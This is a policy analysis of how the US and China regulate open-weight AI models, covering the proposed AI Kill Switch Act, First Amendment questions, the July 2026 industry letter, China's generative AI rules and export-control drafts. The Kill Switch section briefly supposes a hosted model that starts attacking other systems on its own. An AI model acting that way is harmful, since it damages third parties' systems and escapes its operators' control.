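The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do almost nothing about downloaded weights, because its sponsors designed it to regulate companies that run models for others. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, justified the bill's urgency in his office's *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) by pointing to hacks by advanced closed-weight models.

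A company that earns at least $500 million a year from a model it hosts would have to be able to stop the model from answering, suspend accounts and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

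If such a company ran a Chinese open model that started attacking other systems on its own, the Secretary could order the company to switch the model off. The order could not apply to a smaller provider with the same weights or a customer running a private copy, and the bill does not require anyone to delete weights or take down a download page.

The bill also covers deliberate misuse poorly. One kind of incident is conduct that the "developer or operator" did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A criminal who runs a model to attack a bank intends the result, so the attack would count only if the original developer's lack of intent is enough. The wording leaves this open.

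The kill switch bill is unclear about companies that both host a model and publish its weights. SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the kill switch bill has no such limit. Read literally, it would require a large company to be able to shut down a model whose copies are on thousands of private machines, which is impossible. The more natural reading covers only the company's own service, and a short amendment would settle the question. Otherwise, the Department of Homeland Security would have to settle it by regulation. The bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and models every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available.

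### Whether weights are speech

American courts are most suspicious of speech rules that require official permission before publication, known as prior restraints. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway.

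The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the source code of an encryption program was speech and that the government's export licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order restricted what the program did, not what it expressed.

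Weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code does. Programmers write code partly for other programmers to read, while nobody writes weights by hand or can get an idea from reading them. But scientists publish weights to share their results, and others study them to learn how models work. A court could reasonably follow *Corley* and give weights some protection, while allowing a rule aimed at a specific function such as building cyberattacks. A rule against models that express certain political views would be much harder to defend.

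If the First Amendment applies, the procedure for refusing a release matters as much as the reason. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required the censor to bear the burden of proof, any restraint before a court ruling to be brief and for a fixed period, and the court to decide promptly. Under the same rules, an agency reviewing model weights might have 30 days to test a model against published criteria. It would then have to approve the release or ask a judge to stop it and prove its case in court.

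The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline for the Energy Department's tests and provides no route to a court, so slow testing could hold up a release without anyone deciding to refuse it. Yet a short deadline would be hard for evaluators to meet, since CAISI has taken more than a month to publish results on a model that was already public. If an agency missed the deadline, it could still restrict a hosted model later, but it could not recall open weights once they were released. Congress could reduce the problem by letting a judge extend the deadline when early tests show a serious danger.

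Even a lawful refusal to grant a licence might not last. In 1979 the US government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Similarly, a company that had failed to overturn a refusal in court could sue again a few months later if a foreign laboratory had since published a comparable model.

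### The July 2026 letter and the replies

These proposals became a public dispute in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distilling American models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and Microsoft's copy lists more than 200, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

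The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying frontier-model prices, and keep customers from getting locked into one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to fund computing and shared training resources, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They want targeted legal remedies against theft through distillation.

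Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei replied that it had never advocated one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He proposed three measures instead: keeping advanced chips from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Models from start-ups and universities that fall below the threshold would be exempt. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would need China's agreement.

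The two sides agree on more than their quarrel suggested, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) presents them as allies on that point. They disagree about who has to prove what, and when. The letter's signatories want "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release because he doubts that broad access always helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

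Amodei has the better argument on this point, at least for the most capable models. Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when a maker can withdraw its product, but open weights would already have been copied by the time harm was demonstrated. However, his argument supports testing, not a presumption against release, and he says himself that tests should settle whether open models are riskier.

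Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed even though they, like Anthropic, depend on selling closed models. Nvidia, which led the letter, sells chips to whoever runs a model, so free models are good for its business. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they are not evidence that either side is right.

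The most serious objection to licences and compulsory review concerns competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models. A market with a few closed suppliers would concentrate power and make it easier for those suppliers to shape the rules. Brookings also notes that open models can run inside a car or a drone without waiting for a distant server. It adds that a closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders, as they did when Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems.

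The strength of this objection depends on the design. A licence based on a company's internal programmes, as in the 2023 framework, would cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Compulsory tests above a high capability threshold would spare most open developers. They would still apply to start-ups that train large models, such as Reflection AI, which have far less revenue than OpenAI to cover the cost of a delay. A government could pay for the tests and finish them by a fixed date, which would also help the requirement survive a First Amendment challenge. Domestic developers would still be at a disadvantage against foreign developers who skip the tests, unless other countries required them too.

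## China's domestic rules and state support for open models

American testing rules would not bind the Chinese companies that publish most of the leading open models, so Beijing's requirements for those companies matter a great deal. China's main regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public and places few duties on a company that only publishes weights. The government has also promoted open source for years. In 2026 officials began drafting rules for open releases, and observers disagree about how tightly Beijing will restrict them.

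### Publishing weights and offering a service

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide services, including through an API "and other means".

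The measures do not mention open weights. The more natural reading is that publishing them is not a service, because a file generates nothing until someone runs it. Several duties would also make no sense for a laboratory that only uploads a file. Article 9 requires a provider to sign an agreement with each registered user, and Article 14 requires it to stop illegal output when it finds any. But regulators could cite the phrase "other means" if they ever wanted to treat a download as a service.

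| Activity | Do the 2023 measures apply? |
|---|---|
| A laboratory uploads weights and offers nothing else | probably not |
| The laboratory also runs a public chatbot on the model | yes, to the chatbot |
| The laboratory sells API access to the public | yes |
| A manufacturer runs a downloaded model inside its own factories | no |
| A start-up opens a public chatbot built on a downloaded model | yes, and the start-up is the provider |
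| A German company runs the model for German customers | no |

Internal use of models in factories is common in China. The display maker BOE built its Blue Whale model on Chinese open models and uses it in its factories, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). As long as BOE uses the model only internally, it does not need to file anything under the measures.

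The content rules still influence weights that people download abroad. When a provider finds illegal output, Article 14 requires it to correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. If a laboratory runs a public chatbot and publishes the same model, the published weights will probably include those corrections. This would help explain why CAISI found Chinese open models repeating official positions even when it ran them on its own machines.

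### Filing and the security assessment

Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning roughly those that could influence public debate or help people organise. The measures do not define the phrase, but regulators have treated public chatbots as covered. Providers of covered services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

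The assessment covers the training data and the model's answers. TC260, the standards committee that works under the CAC, set out the tests in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024:

- reviewers sample at least 1,000 answers to a bank of test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable;
- the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer;
- it must refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

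The last test discourages providers from making their models refuse anything political in order to pass. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The unacceptable answers are mainly those forbidden by Article 4 of the 2023 measures. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. They must also take steps against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang say the measures are aimed particularly at the safety and security of information content. The measures do not mention hacking or help with biological weapons, the dangers that dominate American debates about open weights.

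After filing, a provider must still label generated images and video, handle complaints, act against users who break the law, and report illegal content to the authorities. Regulators can ask it to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. If it refuses to correct a violation, they can suspend the service.

### Building on someone else's open model

If a Chinese start-up downloads one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, fine-tunes it on legal texts and opens a chatbot to the public, the start-up is the provider and is responsible for what the chatbot writes. Alibaba has the same duties for its own chatbot, but not for the start-up's.

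Article 7 requires the start-up to use training data and a base model from lawful sources. A base model downloaded under an open licence should meet that condition. Article 19 is harder to satisfy because the start-up can describe its legal texts but probably not the data Alibaba used.

TC260-003 dealt with part of this problem by requiring services built on a third party's base model to use one filed with the regulator. This meant the regulator had already examined the base model, and it made unfiled foreign models a poor choice for public services. The CAC has also let services that directly call a filed model use a simpler registration with its local offices. A company that has changed the weights has a weaker claim to this route, because its model is no longer the one the regulator examined.

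China has a separate safety standard for pre-training and fine-tuning data. CSET, which translated the draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, notes that China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had not found a public copy of the full text. A start-up that fine-tunes a model on legal texts therefore has to consider the content of those texts as well as the model's answers.

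The EU makes a fine-tuner responsible as a model provider mainly when it uses a lot of computing power. China's test is whether the public can use the result, regardless of the computing power involved. The start-up would owe the full set of duties even if it had fine-tuned the model for a few hundred dollars. Someone who strips a model's safeguards at great expense and posts the file would probably owe nothing under the measures, although other Chinese laws could still apply. The Chinese test suits censorship, which targets what reaches a large audience, but it works badly against a small group that wants to misuse a model in private.

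A newer rule takes the same approach. Since July 2026, any platform in China that hosts persona chatbots, such as virtual companions, for more than 100,000 monthly users must submit a security assessment to its local CAC office. According to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their tools for creating them before the deadline.

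### What official texts say about open source

The Chinese government has favoured open source in its policy documents since the national AI plan of 2017, and until recently wrote little in them about its risks. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which promotes AI across the economy, encourages academic institutions to count open-source contributions when evaluating scholars' work, as Meinhardt and colleagues explain. This gives researchers a career reason to publish models and code, at almost no cost to the state.

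The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article that commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not single out open models for support or control. The amendments still matter to companies that build on open models, because the 2023 measures rely partly on the Cybersecurity Law for their penalties.

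Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a clearer exemption for open source in a model law on AI published in 2024. Under their draft, which has no legal force, developers who offer a foundation model free and open-source could have their liability reduced or waived if they had a compliance system that met national standards. This requirement for internal controls makes the exemption stricter than the EU's, which depends on the licence and on publishing information about the model.

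China's most detailed official discussion of the risks of open-weight models is in the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese treatment of those risks. The Framework's drafters warned that a flaw in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. According to China Daily, they also wrote in the preface that open lightweight models had made AI systems much easier to deploy.

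The drafters recommend only better assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models, which does not address criminals who modify a model on purpose. Sheehan and Singer call this remedy unsatisfying. It may be weak partly because the companies credited in the document include Alibaba and Huawei, which both publish open models.

Among its general remedies, the Framework recommends removing sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile material from training data, which would give downloaded copies of a model some of the protection O'Brien and colleagues measured. It also recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, but these would work only on hosted models.

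The Framework also has a method for grading risk by how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. A laboratory can estimate only the system's intelligence before it publishes the weights, because users determine the other two. If regulators graded an open model at release, they would have to guess at its uses or assume the worst.

Non-binding documents in China can become rules quickly. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that the CAC had become cautious about new binding law and was using TC260's annual updates to keep its influence. Four months after the first Framework came out in September 2024, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second version,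 TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grading.

In 2026 the standards body began drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. This standard may be the most important of the Chinese texts because it covers the release itself, which the 2023 measures probably do not. It matters whether the standard will be voluntary and whether it will include tests before publication. A separate draft on open-source AI agents, reported in MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*, covers the secure deployment of agents, not the publication of weights.

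### How much the state has helped

State support has helped Chinese open models, but it does not by itself explain their success. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the government played a substantial role, mostly by creating good conditions rather than paying open-weight developers directly. It funded research, trained engineers and helped build computing infrastructure. Some cities also subsidise companies' computing costs, and a growing number of local governments offer money or other help specifically to organisations that work with open-source communities.

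Much of this help goes to AI in general, so it does not explain why companies publish their weights. DeepSeek, which came out of a private hedge fund, seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state money. Its founder was invited to a symposium with Premier Li Qiang only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Z.ai, by contrast, came out of Tsinghua University and has state investors. Moonshot's known backers include Alibaba and Tencent.

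The state has also helped developers of open models by being a customer. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had installed versions of DeepSeek's models, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite. Such installations give a developer revenue from support and adaptation even though the weights are free.

Commercial motives explain more of the decision to publish weights than state policy does. Chinese start-ups short of advanced chips struggle to serve many users while training their next model, and open weights let customers run the models on their own computing power. Publication also attracts investors and staff. Alibaba can earn money when people run Qwen on its cloud. Competition also pushes companies to publish. Baidu, whose chief executive had long defended closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025.

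Officials now present the results as a national achievement. The industry ministry counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. This is a poor measure of use, because one company can download the same model many times and automated systems routinely do. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026) reports that China's national-level open-source AI communities have more than 11 million users.

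### The signals of July 2026

President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, his first appearance there since the event began in 2018. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), he urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and ended by warning about loss of control.

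The day before, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* describes the organization as part of a plan to offer AI as an "international public good" and give developing countries an alternative to American leadership. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, and centres for AI applications run with bodies such as the African Union and the Arab League.

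Homeland Security Newswire points out that an institution able to spread open models could also ration them. WAICO might attach conditions to its members' access to training, technical help and hosted services, but it could not ration weights already on Hugging Face, which any country can download without joining.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, was more guarded about open source than Xi. It tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Developers might only have to keep records of their data and tests, which would change little for large laboratories. They might instead need official approval for each release, which would amount to a licensing requirement.

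### Doubling down, tightening or undecided

The argument that Beijing is increasing its support for open models relies on Xi's speech and on what companies did afterwards. Two days after the speech, Alibaba said it would open its Qwen 3.8 model, having kept Qwen 3.7 closed. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the release. Weeks earlier, the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on advanced AI. The controls would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

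However, Xi's phrase "open source and openness" is weaker evidence of state support for open models than many newspapers assumed. ASPI traces it to the 2017 plan, where it meant sharing research and technology in general, and notes that Xinhua used it to describe chip designs in March 2026. Officials could keep using the phrase and still stop companies from publishing their most capable models.

The main evidence for tightening is a Reuters report from shortly before the conference, summarised in *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (Transpacifica). Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. It relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether any would take effect. *China's AI rise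 is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) also reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent.

Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not yet decided whether to crack down. Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security without settling which comes first. The government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights at any time, so officials must have thought the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

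Webster's view fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the encouragement and the meetings, but he infers a little too much from the releases. Officials may have allowed a model's release because they had no procedure for judging it, and the standards now being drafted could provide one.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would cause a crackdown. The strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, and anyone who used one to spread banned material would have to reach people through platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Smaller models are much cheaper to run, but their users would face the same platform controls. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. If the thieves who reportedly used a DeepSeek-powered tool against South Korean banks had attacked Chinese ones, the commerce ministry's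 discussions might have moved faster. Meinhardt and colleagues also think a serious incident could bring quick restrictions, and cite the campaign against Chinese technology companies that began in late 2020.

Restrictions would probably apply before release. In the Transpacifica post, Webster suggests watching for laboratories that stop publishing their best models and for open models with government-required safeguards. By early December 2026, Moonshot was still publishing its leading model. Z.ai presented its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as its own decision, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for it.

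A ban on future releases would leave users abroad with few new models to replace the ones they have, because Chinese laboratories supplied nearly all the up-to-date open language models in July.

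## Export controls on model weights in the United States and China

Export law gives the Chinese government another way to hold back a release. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the largest Chinese models. The United States adopted its own control on weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, before any company had to comply. Both governments exempted weights that are already public. American developers can generally publish weights without asking permission. Under the Chinese draft, however, publishing the weights of a listed model is itself an export that needs a licence, although MOFCOM promises to grant it almost at once.

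### Why US controls stop at publication

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology. A company needs a licence to send certain items to certain countries or customers. Emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export, and so does sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States.

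The regulations do not apply to most published technology and software. Something counts as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, for example from an open website. An American laboratory that emails its weights to a company in Shanghai is exporting them and may need a licence, but if it posts the same file on Hugging Face for anyone to copy, the file falls outside the regulations and the Shanghai company can download it.

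This exclusion lets scientists publish without asking the government, and officials don't have to try to control information that foreigners can already read. It suits model weights less well than journal articles, because a file that can be used to write working cyberattacks is closer to a tool than to a description of one.

The US Commerce Department generally exempts published software from export controls, but it has made exceptions. Publishers of some encryption source code must still notify the government, and certain files that let a machine make a gun remain controlled even when someone posts them online. The department could write a similar exception for open weights with specified abilities, but it would likely face a First Amendment challenge.

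### The 2025 diffusion rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, appeared on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also added a control on model weights, category 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology).

Export control category 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53 use the same threshold (ChinaTalk, 2026). Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, except to recipients headquartered in allied and partner countries (Wiley, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*).

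The rule did not control open-weight models, whatever their training compute. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open one, since foreigners could already download a more powerful model. The effect of this exemption depends on how officials would have measured power. If they had used training compute, it would have had little effect, because the open models that Chinese laboratories publish are trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. If they had used performance, Kimi K3 alone would have been enough to exempt every closed model weaker than it.

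BIS justified the control by citing assessments from US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS also expected large benefits from vetted users having the same models, so it chose licences over a ban.

These dangers are no smaller when a model is open. The drafters judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed its risks for the time being, which was roughly NTIA's position six months earlier. That was defensible in January 2025, when the strongest models were closed. But the exemption also covered any future release, however powerful, and a dangerous open release would also have loosened the control on weaker closed models.

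By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, the compute threshold would have covered Grok 4 but not the stronger GPT-5.

Critics of the rule focused on its chip controls. Nvidia attacked the rule publicly, and governments outside the group of closest allies objected to the limits on how many chips their countries could buy. The Trump administration agreed that the rule burdened American companies and offended friendly countries. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Companies did not have to comply until 15 May, so nobody ever needed a licence under 4E091, and there is no evidence of how well a licensing system for weights works in practice.

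### The directive to Anthropic

Thirteen months later, Commerce used export law against two hosted models without any special category for weights. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce had revoked the order by early July, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities dated 6 July.

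The directive's legal basis was open to question. A hosted model's weights stay on the operator's servers, and foreign customers receive only its outputs. BIS's older guidance on cloud computing generally did not treat remote use of software as an export of that software.

If its reading is right, Commerce has strong powers over weights that are still private. Giving a foreign company the weights is more clearly an export than answering its questions, so Commerce could require licences by letter, one developer at a time, without reviving 4E091 or publishing a threshold.

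These powers largely disappear once a model's weights are public, because the export regulations exclude published information. Commerce could require Anthropic to get a licence before letting a Canadian student chat with Fable 5, while the same student could freely download an open model with similar abilities. A company that received a letter imposing such a requirement might escape it by publishing the weights. Anthropic had no commercial reason to do that, and no one has tested whether Commerce could have forbidden it.

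### Where export controls can still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Publishing a model's weights removes the most obvious chokepoint, the model file, so controls must target things that are still scarce or private.

Advanced chips are the strongest candidate for export controls. They are physical, few companies make them, and a laboratory needs thousands of them to train a leading model. However, chip controls work slowly and do not restrict existing models.

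Export controls can also cover weights that a developer has not published. A licence requirement can stop a deliberate sale, and it lets prosecutors charge someone who smuggles a copy out. The requirement becomes less useful as open models catch up. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, keeping a closed model's weights from a foreign hacker protects its lead on those tasks for about that long.

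Governments can also control know-how. An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and the lessons of failed experiments, which makes it harder for a rival to build the next model. The US rule focused on the weights, while China's draft also covers this private knowledge.

### What China proposes to control

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In recent years most additions concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials, industries that China dominates. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

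The entry that matters most for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models. It would require a licence for the weights, important intermediate versions from training, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the entry if any one of these is true:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
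- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

The Straits Times reported that the parameter and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", the Chinese legal term for data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) both treat important data as a separate trigger. The two firms are probably right because they describe the draft entry by entry. If the newspaper were right, a laboratory could avoid the control by keeping such data out of its training set.

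The compute test currently has no effect. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP as of 20 October, and the largest used about 2 × 10^25. The parameter test fits Chinese designs much better because it counts the inactive parameters of mixture-of-experts models. Four Chinese models already exceeded two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion.

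The ranking test is the broadest. According to ChinaTalk, the drafters list overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls worldwide, safety and training efficiency among the qualifying measures, but do not name a ranking body. A small, cheap model could qualify because many people use it. If regulators accepted OpenRouter's usage ranking, they could treat all seven Chinese open-weight models in its August top ten as listed. Akin notes that the test uses a model's ranking at the time of export, so a developer might not know whether a future version will need a licence.

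Other entries cover training data and cyber abilities. China would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and require licences to export those trained on important data. The important-data entry would not apply if such data made up no more than 0.1% of a model's training set and the developer met conditions such as preventing the model from reproducing it. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain would not count. A model with two trillion parameters would still be controlled even if one of these exceptions applied.

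The draft would also prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI tools that help find software flaws would need a licence. The prohibitions threaten open releases most, because developers can get a licence for a restricted technology but not for a prohibited one.

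### What the exemptions for open source do

The catalogue exempts AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so a company in Brazil could keep using and modifying them after the catalogue takes effect.

MOFCOM told reporters that open-sourcing is among the exports eligible for automatic licences and similar simplified procedures, which would basically let a company export as soon as it files (reprinted in full by the Chinese technology site IT之家, 2026). Publishing a listed model for the first time would therefore require a filing, after which the exemption for public technology would apply.

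Automatic licences are a light burden, but they matter legally. Under the revised catalogue, an official would see each major release, which the 2023 rules on generative AI probably do not require, and MOFCOM could later slow the procedure or attach conditions to it. According to Akin, the ministry has not published all the details of the simplified procedures.

Publishing the weights would not lift the controls on everything else in the entry. If Moonshot posted a new model but kept its training methods secret, it could share the weights with anyone but would still need a licence to teach those methods to a foreign partner.

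The answers also cover the other ways in which a model can reach foreign users. For a listed model in the restricted category:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, app or web service | outside the control |
| Lightweight version on a customer's device | outside the control |
| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | automatic licence available |
| Private delivery of weights to a foreign customer | ordinary licence |
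| Open-source publication | automatic licence, then exempt as public technology |

China would thus not control the kind of access that Commerce treated as an export in June. MOFCOM's test is whether the technology moves from China to another country, and a customer who only receives a model's answers does not receive the technology. This favours companies that keep their models closed and sell access. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight" deployment in detail, so a developer cannot assume it is safe to send a compressed version of a listed model abroad just because it runs on a laptop.

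Foreign cloud companies could have trouble getting Chinese models whose weights are not published. Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services, among others. Amazon can host published weights without a Chinese licence, but if Z.ai stopped publishing its weights, it would need an export licence to give Amazon a copy of any model on China's control list.

### The registration duty and what followed

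The licensing rules are only a proposal, but a registration requirement began on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, and must also register exports already under way. The requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. MOFCOM can add other cases.

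Exporters use the form to report the recipient's identity and location, the intended use of the technology and the value of the export. ChinaTalk found no precedent for a registration requirement alongside a draft catalogue and thinks MOFCOM wants better data before deciding what to license. Registration is not a licence and does not require the exporter to wait for approval, but it gives the government notice of a planned release while officials can still intervene.

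It is unclear whether publishing weights triggers the duty to register. A public licence authorises people abroad to use Chinese technology, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of a registrable export. But a laboratory that posts weights on Hugging Face cannot name the recipients or the price. The registration form has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be meant for open-source releases. Exporters must decide for themselves whether the duty applies, so a cautious laboratory would register.

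The rule on changes of control would affect open-weight developers that sell themselves to foreign companies. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. Under the new catalogue, officials could refuse a similar sale on export-control grounds, even if the start-up's weights were public, because the buyer would also acquire its unpublished methods.

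The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. MOFCOM does not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed on 3 December. The registration duty therefore remains in force, with no announced end date.

Developers had started to adapt before the consultation ended. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities. Tencent reduced these abilities in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights.

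The timing suggests that the draft influenced these decisions but does not prove it. Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3.7 closed in the summer, before the draft existed, and it has an obvious commercial reason to sell access to its best model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation. The reduction in cyber abilities is easier to connect with the draft, since developers could not legally publish a model that fell under a prohibition.

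### One model under both systems

Suppose a laboratory has trained but not released a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active for each token. The model trained on 42 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its main training run took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If every parameter had been active, the same run would have taken about 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

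The diffusion rule would not have controlled the model, whose training compute was half the threshold. The laboratory could have published the weights, sold them to a foreign bank or kept them closed without a 4E091 licence. The dense version would have exceeded the threshold, so selling its weights to the bank could have required a licence, but publishing them still would not have.

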